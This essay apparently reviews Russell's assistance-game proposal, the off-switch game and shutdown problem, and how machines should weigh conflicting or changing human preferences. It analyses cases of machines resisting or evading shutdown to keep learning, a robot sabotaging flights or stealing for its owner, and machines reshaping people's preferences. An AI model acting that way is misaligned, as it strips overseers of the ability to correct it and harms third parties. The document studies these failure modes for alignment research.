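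One machine in ten has a sign error in its code and assigns the risky action a value of 2 + 52θ. This is either 2 or 54, both more than 1, so nothing she tells the machine about θ will change its choice. The error coincides with θ = 1 in 0.1 × 0.5 = 5 per cent of cases. She loses 50 in each of these cases, which lowers the average by 2.5. Even if the machines do as well as possible in all other cases, the average is about −1.

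An off switch does not help her. Suppose she can order a shutdown after the machine has started on the risky course but before it does any harm. Shutting down is worth 0. The faulty machine may treat her order as evidence about θ, but whatever it concludes, it expects to gain by carrying on. The off-switch theorem does not protect her, because it assumes that the machine's beliefs about her utility are sound.

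Carey compares this with a machine whose code forces it to obey a shutdown order, whatever it calculates. The person can then recommend the safe action, which a working machine will take, and shut the machine down if it is faulty. The person's payoff is 1 in 90 per cent of cases and 0 in the rest, an average of 0.9.

This also fails if a faulty machine can avoid the situation in which the order works. Carey tries two repairs. A large reward for shutting down makes working machines shut down too, so the person gets nothing. A reward equal to what the machine would lose by shutting down removes its reason to resist, but then even a tiny benefit from avoiding the switch, such as reusing its parts, will lead the machine to avoid it. He would prefer a small shutdown module, simple enough to verify, which the rest of the machine has no reason to remove and some slight reason to keep. He thinks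 such a design is feasible but does not provide one.

He also finds a case that the check proposed by Milli and colleagues would miss. In that check, a robot obeys early orders while testing whether its model explains them. Suppose a programming error makes the robot treat two actions as one. A person keeps choosing the better action, and the robot predicts her choices perfectly. It then takes over and always performs the worse one. If the better action was shutting down, the robot will never shut down again.

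Carey's 10 per cent is an invented figure. He notes that a wrong prior can do the same damage as a crude mistake like a sign error, and a prior is much easier to get wrong. An incentive based on the machine's own beliefs is least reliable when the designers have made an error that nobody has noticed, which is also when people most need an off switch.

### Fully updated deference

Even a machine with no faulty code might have only a temporary reason to defer. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, a wiki article that presents the view of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sets out the argument. The scores in the version below are invented for illustration, and a score of 1 is the best the machine could do if it already knew what people wanted.

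1. The machine has three hypotheses about what people want, each with a probability of a third. It starts acting on the first.
2. People rush to switch it off. It concludes that the first hypothesis was wrong, and the other two now have a probability of a half each.
3. A compromise between these two is worth 0.5.
4. If it shuts down, people will pursue what they want by themselves. They are less capable than the machine, but they know which hypothesis is right, so this is worth 0.7.
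5. If it stays on, learns from people which hypothesis is right and then acts on it, the result is worth 0.95.

The last option makes the machine resist a shutdown it would otherwise carry out. People's knowledge makes shutting down attractive in step 4, but it also makes them worth learning from in step 5. Expecting to learn from them already gives the machine a reason to keep running, even if it has learned nothing yet.

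Designers might try to make the machine believe that watching people will not settle what they prefer. But if people's behaviour had no connection with the right hypothesis about their preferences, the machine would have no reason to defer to them. And once it expects no more useful evidence, it can choose whichever action is best on average across the hypotheses it still considers possible.

The off-switch game has no equivalent of step 5, because the person's decision is the robot's only source of evidence. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues called this an important limitation. They wrote that a robot with other sources of evidence might disable its switch, learn from those sources and only then decide whether to act.

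Whether this matters depends on the hypotheses. If one of them is right and the machine can identify it, people really would be better off leaving the machine on. If all of them are wrong, the 0.95 is only the machine's estimate, and people may be trying to switch it off because they can see its mistake.

### Russell and Yudkowsky

In October 2022 the blog Astral Codex Ten published an exchange on this point between Russell and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder. The blog's example was a machine whose goal is to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. The machine asks people which colour they like, and when they answer red, it kills them all and makes red paperclips.

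Russell replied that a machine could reach this state only if its prior gave zero probability to everything except paperclips of one colour or another. He argued that a sound prior would never exclude the truth, and that a machine that was still uncertain would act cautiously, ask permission and observe more. Yudkowsky answered that a machine stops exploring when more evidence is no longer worth the effort of getting it, which can happen well before it is certain. He added that the machine can predict this point and protect itself until then.

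Russell also applied the off-switch theorem to the plan of staying on and watching. If the machine is not sure that watching is harmless, perhaps because it is using scarce resources or blocking a railway line, it should ask first. He saw no problem if watching is guaranteed to be harmless. Yudkowsky did not answer this directly in the published exchange, but the hotel example suggests a reply, since a machine that is nearly sure watching is harmless will stop asking if it thinks people might refuse by mistake.

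Russell and Yudkowsky disagreed most sharply about how wrong the machine's final beliefs would be. Russell argued that if the machine settled on a utility function that gave people 99.9 per cent of what the true one would, the result would still be "probably way better than their own unaided efforts". Yudkowsky thinks that any learning rule anyone can now state would settle so far from human values that acting on the result would destroy everything people care about. Russell's figure doesn't show that errors in learning would cause so small a loss. Yudkowsky's forecast is also unproven, and he offers it as a judgement about every rule proposed so far.

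Russell and Yudkowsky were closer on whether learning preferences is progress at all. Russell compared it to writing a correct square-root algorithm instead of guessing the root of a trillion-digit number. Yudkowsky agreed that a rule for learning human preferences is almost certainly much simpler than the preferences themselves. But he argued that even a perfect rule would produce a machine that people could trust to rule them but could not correct. If its designers had left out one line of code, it would not let them add it.

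A machine may give a person's true preferences a positive probability and still never converge on them, because a false hypothesis can predict the same behaviour. For example, a chess player who wants to win and picks the best moves plays exactly like one who wants to lose and picks the worst moves for that goal. To show that machines can learn preferences from behaviour, Russell therefore also needs sound assumptions about how people choose.

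Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, similarly argues that specifying an update rule that ends at a desirable goal only restates the problem of specifying one, and that the uncertainty is a distraction. Defenders of utility uncertainty reply that this objection treats two separate problems as one. They argue that if the machine's prior includes the truth and it reasons well, it will resist shutdown only when shutdown would be bad for people. If it misjudges whether shutdown would be bad, the fault lies in its prior or its reasoning, and such faults threaten almost any design. This is a good answer to the claim that uncertainty is useless. But many critics wanted a machine that people can correct precisely because they expect its prior to be wrong, and the reply does not give them one.

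Thorstad (2026) is more hopeful. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, he argues that an urgent request to shut down is credible evidence that something terrible may happen otherwise, so a machine that cares about human preferences would often want to comply. The machine does not have to be fully aligned, as long as it is not so confused or indifferent that it would cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning. Deference is therefore more likely in the most serious cases, provided the machine has a hypothesis that would explain the warning.

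### Shutdown without uncertainty about preferences

Some designs secure shutdown in other ways. Nayebi proves that if a machine with ranked objectives learns them imperfectly, the probability of a safety violation stays within a bound that grows with the errors. Benavoli and colleagues keep the assistance game but also give a shutdown order absolute priority over the task. Thornley's *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between courses of events of the same length, which removes the incentive to extend their own operation. Carissa Cullen and colleagues have trained agents in small grid worlds to behave this way. Thorstad objects that such an agent chooses at random between a short run and a long one even when the long run would let it do far more good, so the loss in performance has no upper limit.

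## Whose preferences count, and whether preferences are the right target

Russell's first principle refers to human preferences in general, but people want incompatible things. In chapter 9 of *Human Compatible*, he considers how a machine should choose between conflicting preferences and leaves several questions open.

### Loyal robots and impartial ones

The simplest design is a robot that serves only its owner. In Russell's example, Harriet has forgotten her anniversary dinner and arranged to meet a secretary-general that evening. Her robot, Robbie, frees her for the dinner by delaying the secretary-general's plane with a computer malfunction. Robbie would know that Harriet would object if she cared about other people, but if she doesn't, he might also steal for her from online bank accounts. Making her legally liable would only teach him to avoid detection. Prohibitions would still leave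 him free to jump queues, or to walk past someone having a heart attack so that her ice cream does not melt.

A robot that gives equal weight to everyone's preferences has the opposite fault. If Harriet comes home hungry, her robot Robbie might tell her to make her own dinner because people in Somalia need him more. Nobody would buy such a robot, so it would never help anyone. Russell suggests giving Robbie some extra loyalty to Harriet, perhaps related to what she paid for him.

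In his review, *Russell's Human Compatible*, the economist Robin Hanson points out that giving Harriet any extra weight could bring the cheating back. Suppose Robbie counts her utility three times as heavily as a stranger's. A theft that raises her utility by 10 and lowers the stranger's by 20 then scores 3 × 10 − 20 = 10, so he steals. Hanson is not very worried, because he expects most people to have robots, which would watch for cheating and work together to discourage it. That may deal with offences the other robots can detect, but it gives less protection to people who own no robot.

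### Adding up preferences

Russell takes a broadly utilitarian approach, in which a machine should give everyone's preferences equal weight and maximize the sum of their utilities. Like the economist John Harsanyi, he lets people decide what is good for them.

Critics of utilitarianism often object that it would permit killing one person to give their organs to five others. Russell replies that such a policy would make everyone's life intolerably insecure. This reply is weaker if a machine could kill without being detected. But Russell could add that most people would prefer a future without secret killings, even if they would never find out about them.

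Harsanyi's social aggregation theorem supports adding utilities up. It has four premises, the last of which Harsanyi left unstated:

1. Each person's preferences obey the axioms of expected utility theory.
2. The choices a machine makes for the group obey them too.
3. If everyone is indifferent between two options, so is the machine.
4. Everyone has the same beliefs about what is likely to happen.

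It follows that the machine must maximize a weighted sum of people's utilities. The forum post *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* warns that a machine using any other rule could make a choice that is worse for everybody. Suppose a machine judges each outcome by the utility of whoever is worst off. It can give Ann and Bob 4 each, or toss a coin and give the winner 10 and the loser 0. Both prefer the coin toss, which is worth 5 to each on average. But the toss always leaves someone with 0, so the machine gives them 4 each. An egalitarian can still reject the second premise, and deny that a group should treat risk as a single person would.

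The theorem also assumes a fixed population. Russell admits that nobody has a satisfactory way to compare futures with different numbers of people, although a machine advising on climate policy might have to compare them.

### Comparing one person's utility with another's

Harsanyi's theorem does not determine the weights. He argued separately for equal ones, but equal weights mean little unless everyone's utilities are on the same scale, and we cannot tell from behaviour alone whether they are. Suppose Ann values option x at 6 and option y at 4, while Bob values x at 3 and y at 4. Option x has the higher total, 9 to 8. If we triple Bob's numbers, to 9 and 12, he still makes the same choices, even between gambles, but y now has the higher total, 16 to 15.

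The economist William Stanley Jevons concluded in 1871 that nobody could compare the feelings of two minds, and Kenneth Arrow later called such comparisons meaningless. Russell, however, suspects that people's preference scales seldom differ by very large factors. A machine could start with a broad prior over each person's scale and learn more by observation, perhaps with help from neuroscience. He finds it odd to insist that one person enjoys a lollipop a thousand times more than another when both smile alike and their brains respond alike. The machine could also compare pleasures and pains using a common unit, such as five extra minutes in an airport departure lounge.

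These suggestions are sensible, but each needs an assumption that Bob's choices cannot test. If the machine multiplies his numbers by an unknown factor, it favours x when its average estimate of the factor is below 2 and y when above 2. To revise that estimate, it must assume that similar smiles or brain activity mean similar feelings, or that five minutes of waiting bothers everyone equally. Brain measurements are also hard to count as behaviour, which the third principle relies on.

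A defender can instead treat the choice of scale as a question of fairness. Designers could set each person's best option at 1 and worst at 0, and then x and y would tie. Or they could make each person's utilities add up to 1, and x would win by about 1.03 to 0.97. Both rules give people an equal say in some sense, so the designers would have to choose between them on moral grounds.

The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a "utility monster" whose feelings are so intense that maximizing total utility would mean giving it almost everything. Russell takes the idea seriously, since people are in a sense utility monsters compared with rats. For comparisons between people, he relies on his guess that their utility scales are similar.

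### Spite and envy

Some people want others to do badly. Russell models a person's utility as her own well-being plus a caring factor times someone else's well-being, and the factor is negative in these cases. If Alice's caring factor for Bob is c, and a robot adds up their utilities, Bob's well-being has a total weight of 1 + c.

This favours selfish people. If Alice doesn't care about Bob but his caring factor for her is 0.5, her well-being has a weight of 1.5 and his a weight of 1, so Robbie will tend to leave her better off. Russell writes that Bob would be at peace with this and would even resist a transfer back to him. In this model, however, Bob would usually welcome the transfer. If Robbie is indifferent to a small transfer from Alice to Bob, it might raise Bob's well-being by 3 and lower Alice's by 2, which raises Bob's utility by 3 − 0.5 × 2 = 2.

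If Alice is spiteful, c, the weight she gives to Bob's wellbeing relative to her own, is negative. If c is below −1, the robot Robbie will try to harm Bob. Harsanyi's solution was to ignore preferences that come from sadism, envy, resentment or malice. Russell cautiously agrees about sadism and malice. He is less sure about envy and pride, which are far more common and may be essential to self-respect.

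Envy is also hard to separate from a lack of concern. Suppose Alice's caring factor for Bob is 0.6, but she also gains or loses 0.4 for every unit by which she is better or worse off than he is. Her utility is then 1.4 times her well-being plus 0.2 times his. She makes the same choices as someone with no envy and a caring factor of about 0.14. A robot designed to remove only her envy could not tell from those choices how much concern to leave. Removing it would also require designers to decide which preferences count, although Russell wants them to avoid installing their own values.

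### When people disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's fourth premise fails whenever people have different beliefs. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, give an example with a cake. Alice and Bob each value half the cake at 20 and all of it at 30, whatever its colour. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will be green. If their robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this bet.

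A robot with fixed weights cannot carry out the bet. With equal weights, it splits the cake whatever the colour. If it favours Alice enough to give her all of a red cake, it would also give her all of a green one. A plan is Pareto optimal if nobody can improve it for one person without making it worse for another. In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) prove that a robot following such a plan must multiply each person's weight by the probability that person gave to what the robot has observed. If the weights start equal and the cake is red, they become 0.9 for Alice and 0.1 for Bob, and Alice gets the whole cake. Over time, the robot favours whoever predicts its observations better.

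Both people accept this in advance, but one of them ends up with nothing, and the total is 30 instead of 40. The result also assumes that each person knows what the other believes and still disagrees. It therefore applies better to business partners or countries negotiating a treaty than to people who never agreed to bet and would lose influence because someone had taught them falsehoods.

### People who mislead the machine

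In an assistance game with one person, she and the robot share a payoff, so she has no reason to deceive it. With several people, each may try to steer the robot towards their own goals. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) applies the philosopher Allan Gibbard's results about voting to this problem. Ideally, everyone would have a strategy that is best whatever the others do. When demonstrations matter little compared with what the robot does later, a non-random rule for choosing the robot's actions can give everyone such a strategy only if it limits the robot to two courses of action or lets one person choose. A rule that uses chance can do so only if it is a mixture of similarly restricted rules.

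Fickinger and colleagues then look at a case in which people lose something by lying. In their "bandit apprentice" game, people take turns choosing between levers, as on a row of slot machines, and each lever gives each person a fixed payoff. The robot sees their choices but not their payoffs. At the end, it pulls one lever itself, aiming for the highest total payoff for the group. Suppose levers A, B and C are worth 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 to Ann. Each time she pulls a lever other than A, she loses at least 0.1, while the robot's pull is worth at most 0.5 to her. If she has more than ten turns and misleads the robot on over half of them, she loses more than she could gain.

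This protection depends on a long period of learning and a short period of action. A household robot that watched people for a week and then served them for years would give them a much stronger reason to lie.

Even honest choices may not tell the robot which option is best overall. Suppose levers A, B and C are worth 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 to Ann, and 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5 to Bob. Ann pulls A and Bob pulls C, but B has the highest total, at 0.8 compared with 0.6 for each of the others. Fickinger and colleagues propose that the robot should refuse to carry out a choice that a person has already made, so that people also reveal their second and third choices. The total can still fall well short of the best possible, and the worst-case gap grows with the number of levers. The analysis also assumes that each person's payoffs add up to 1, which builds in an answer to how Ann's payoffs should be compared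 with Bob's.

### Whether people have a utility function

A more basic objection is that preferences are the wrong target. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, attack four theses:

1. People behave roughly as if they were maximizing a utility function.
2. To be rational is to maximize expected utility, and designers should hold AI systems to this standard.
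3. Aligning a system with one person means satisfying that person's preferences as far as possible.
4. Aligning it with many people means satisfying their combined preferences.

Russell defends versions of the last two but accepts the first only with heavy qualifications, because he thinks people fall far short of rationality. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct their preferences from more basic reasons and values. Some of those values may have no common measure, so a person's preferences may be incomplete, leaving some pairs of options unranked.

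Philosophers often test for incomplete preferences by slightly improving one option. Suppose Alice cannot choose between becoming a teacher and becoming a musician. If she valued the two careers equally, an extra £500 a year for teaching would lead her to choose it. If she still cannot choose, she neither preferred one career nor valued the two equally. No single utility function can represent this, because it assigns each career a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is higher.

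The robot in an assistance game is unsure which utility function a person has but assumes that she has one. In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026; first posted December 2025) calls this assumption a moral commitment disguised as a modelling choice. Following the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, he argues that some values, such as liberty and equality, have no correct weighting, so further learning cannot find one. If he is right, the robot's prior assigns zero probability to the truth. The robot would treat a choice the person made arbitrarily as evidence of a slight preference, and might then act on that preference without asking her.

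Designers could let the robot consider incomplete preferences too, as Benavoli and colleagues recommend. Spizzirri replies that the robot must still act, so it would have to weigh the values, choose arbitrarily, or ask a person each time, which is impractical on a large scale. But Russell wants an uncertain machine to ask about hard cases, and it could ask only about those that matter.

Russell can also reply that his critics attack a narrower idea of preferences than his, since a person's ranking of whole futures can reflect fairness, loyalty or concern for strangers. He calls everyday choices only indirect evidence of that ranking. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* says the machine should respond to human values and needs "whatever they are", so nobody has to list these concerns for it. Alice's indecision might disappear if she could see both careers in full. Russell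 expects a clear preference to emerge in many cases, but his theory needs one in every case. If Alice saw both lives and still could not rank them, a utility function would misrepresent her.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead align each system with standards that suit its social role, such as the standards for a good assistant. The people affected would negotiate these standards. This avoids measuring everything people care about on one scale, and it allows different systems to follow different standards. But powerful groups may dominate the negotiations. A machine that treated the agreed standards as complete would also repeat the mistake of the standard model, so some of the uncertainty Russell proposes would still be useful.

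Preferences remain the usual target in practice. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. Most did not define values and relied heavily on preferences instead. The sample leans towards methods that use preference data, because the researchers found the papers by tracing citations of four well-known works on language assistants and training from human feedback.

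### Preferences that change

Even one person's preferences can conflict over time. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) asks whether a machine should serve someone as she was in 2022, as she will be in 2035, or some average of the two. Doctors face a similar question, because people's wishes about treatment often change dramatically once they are seriously ill. In an experiment that Russell describes in the book, people held a hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. Another trial added 30 seconds in slightly warmer water. Most chose to repeat the longer trial, although it involved more discomfort. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman explained this by distinguishing a self that has experiences from a self that remembers them and makes the choices.

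A machine can also change what people want. Suppose Harriet hopes to write a novel, and the machine can satisfy her only to a score of 0.4, but could reach 0.95 by making her content to watch television. If it scores the result by her later preferences, it has a reason to change her. If it scores the result by her present preferences, it lacks that reason, but it may try to stop her from changing in ways she would later be glad of.

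Russell wants machines to serve people's current preferences and to learn which ways of changing those preferences are acceptable to people. Many people would accept travel, debate or quiet reflection, even without knowing where these would lead. This approach would rule out crude manipulation, but, as Russell acknowledges, people may disagree about which influences are neutral. In 2024 Micah Carroll, Russell and colleagues studied a formal model in which a machine can influence a person's changing goals. They compared eight definitions of alignment and found that each either allowed undesirable influence or made the machine too cautious.

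In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) conclude that designers should aim to govern how AI affects the development of people's preferences, as well as whether it satisfies them. They want any changes in preferences to be ones that people endorse on reflection, and they want limits on manipulation. Somebody would still have to set those limits, and people would disagree about them too.

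Kanwal and Tran also cite evidence that asking people what they want can affect the answer. People view a medical treatment more favourably when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, even when the figures are equivalent. A robot that defers must describe its plan to the person before she decides, and its choice of words could affect whether she switches it off.
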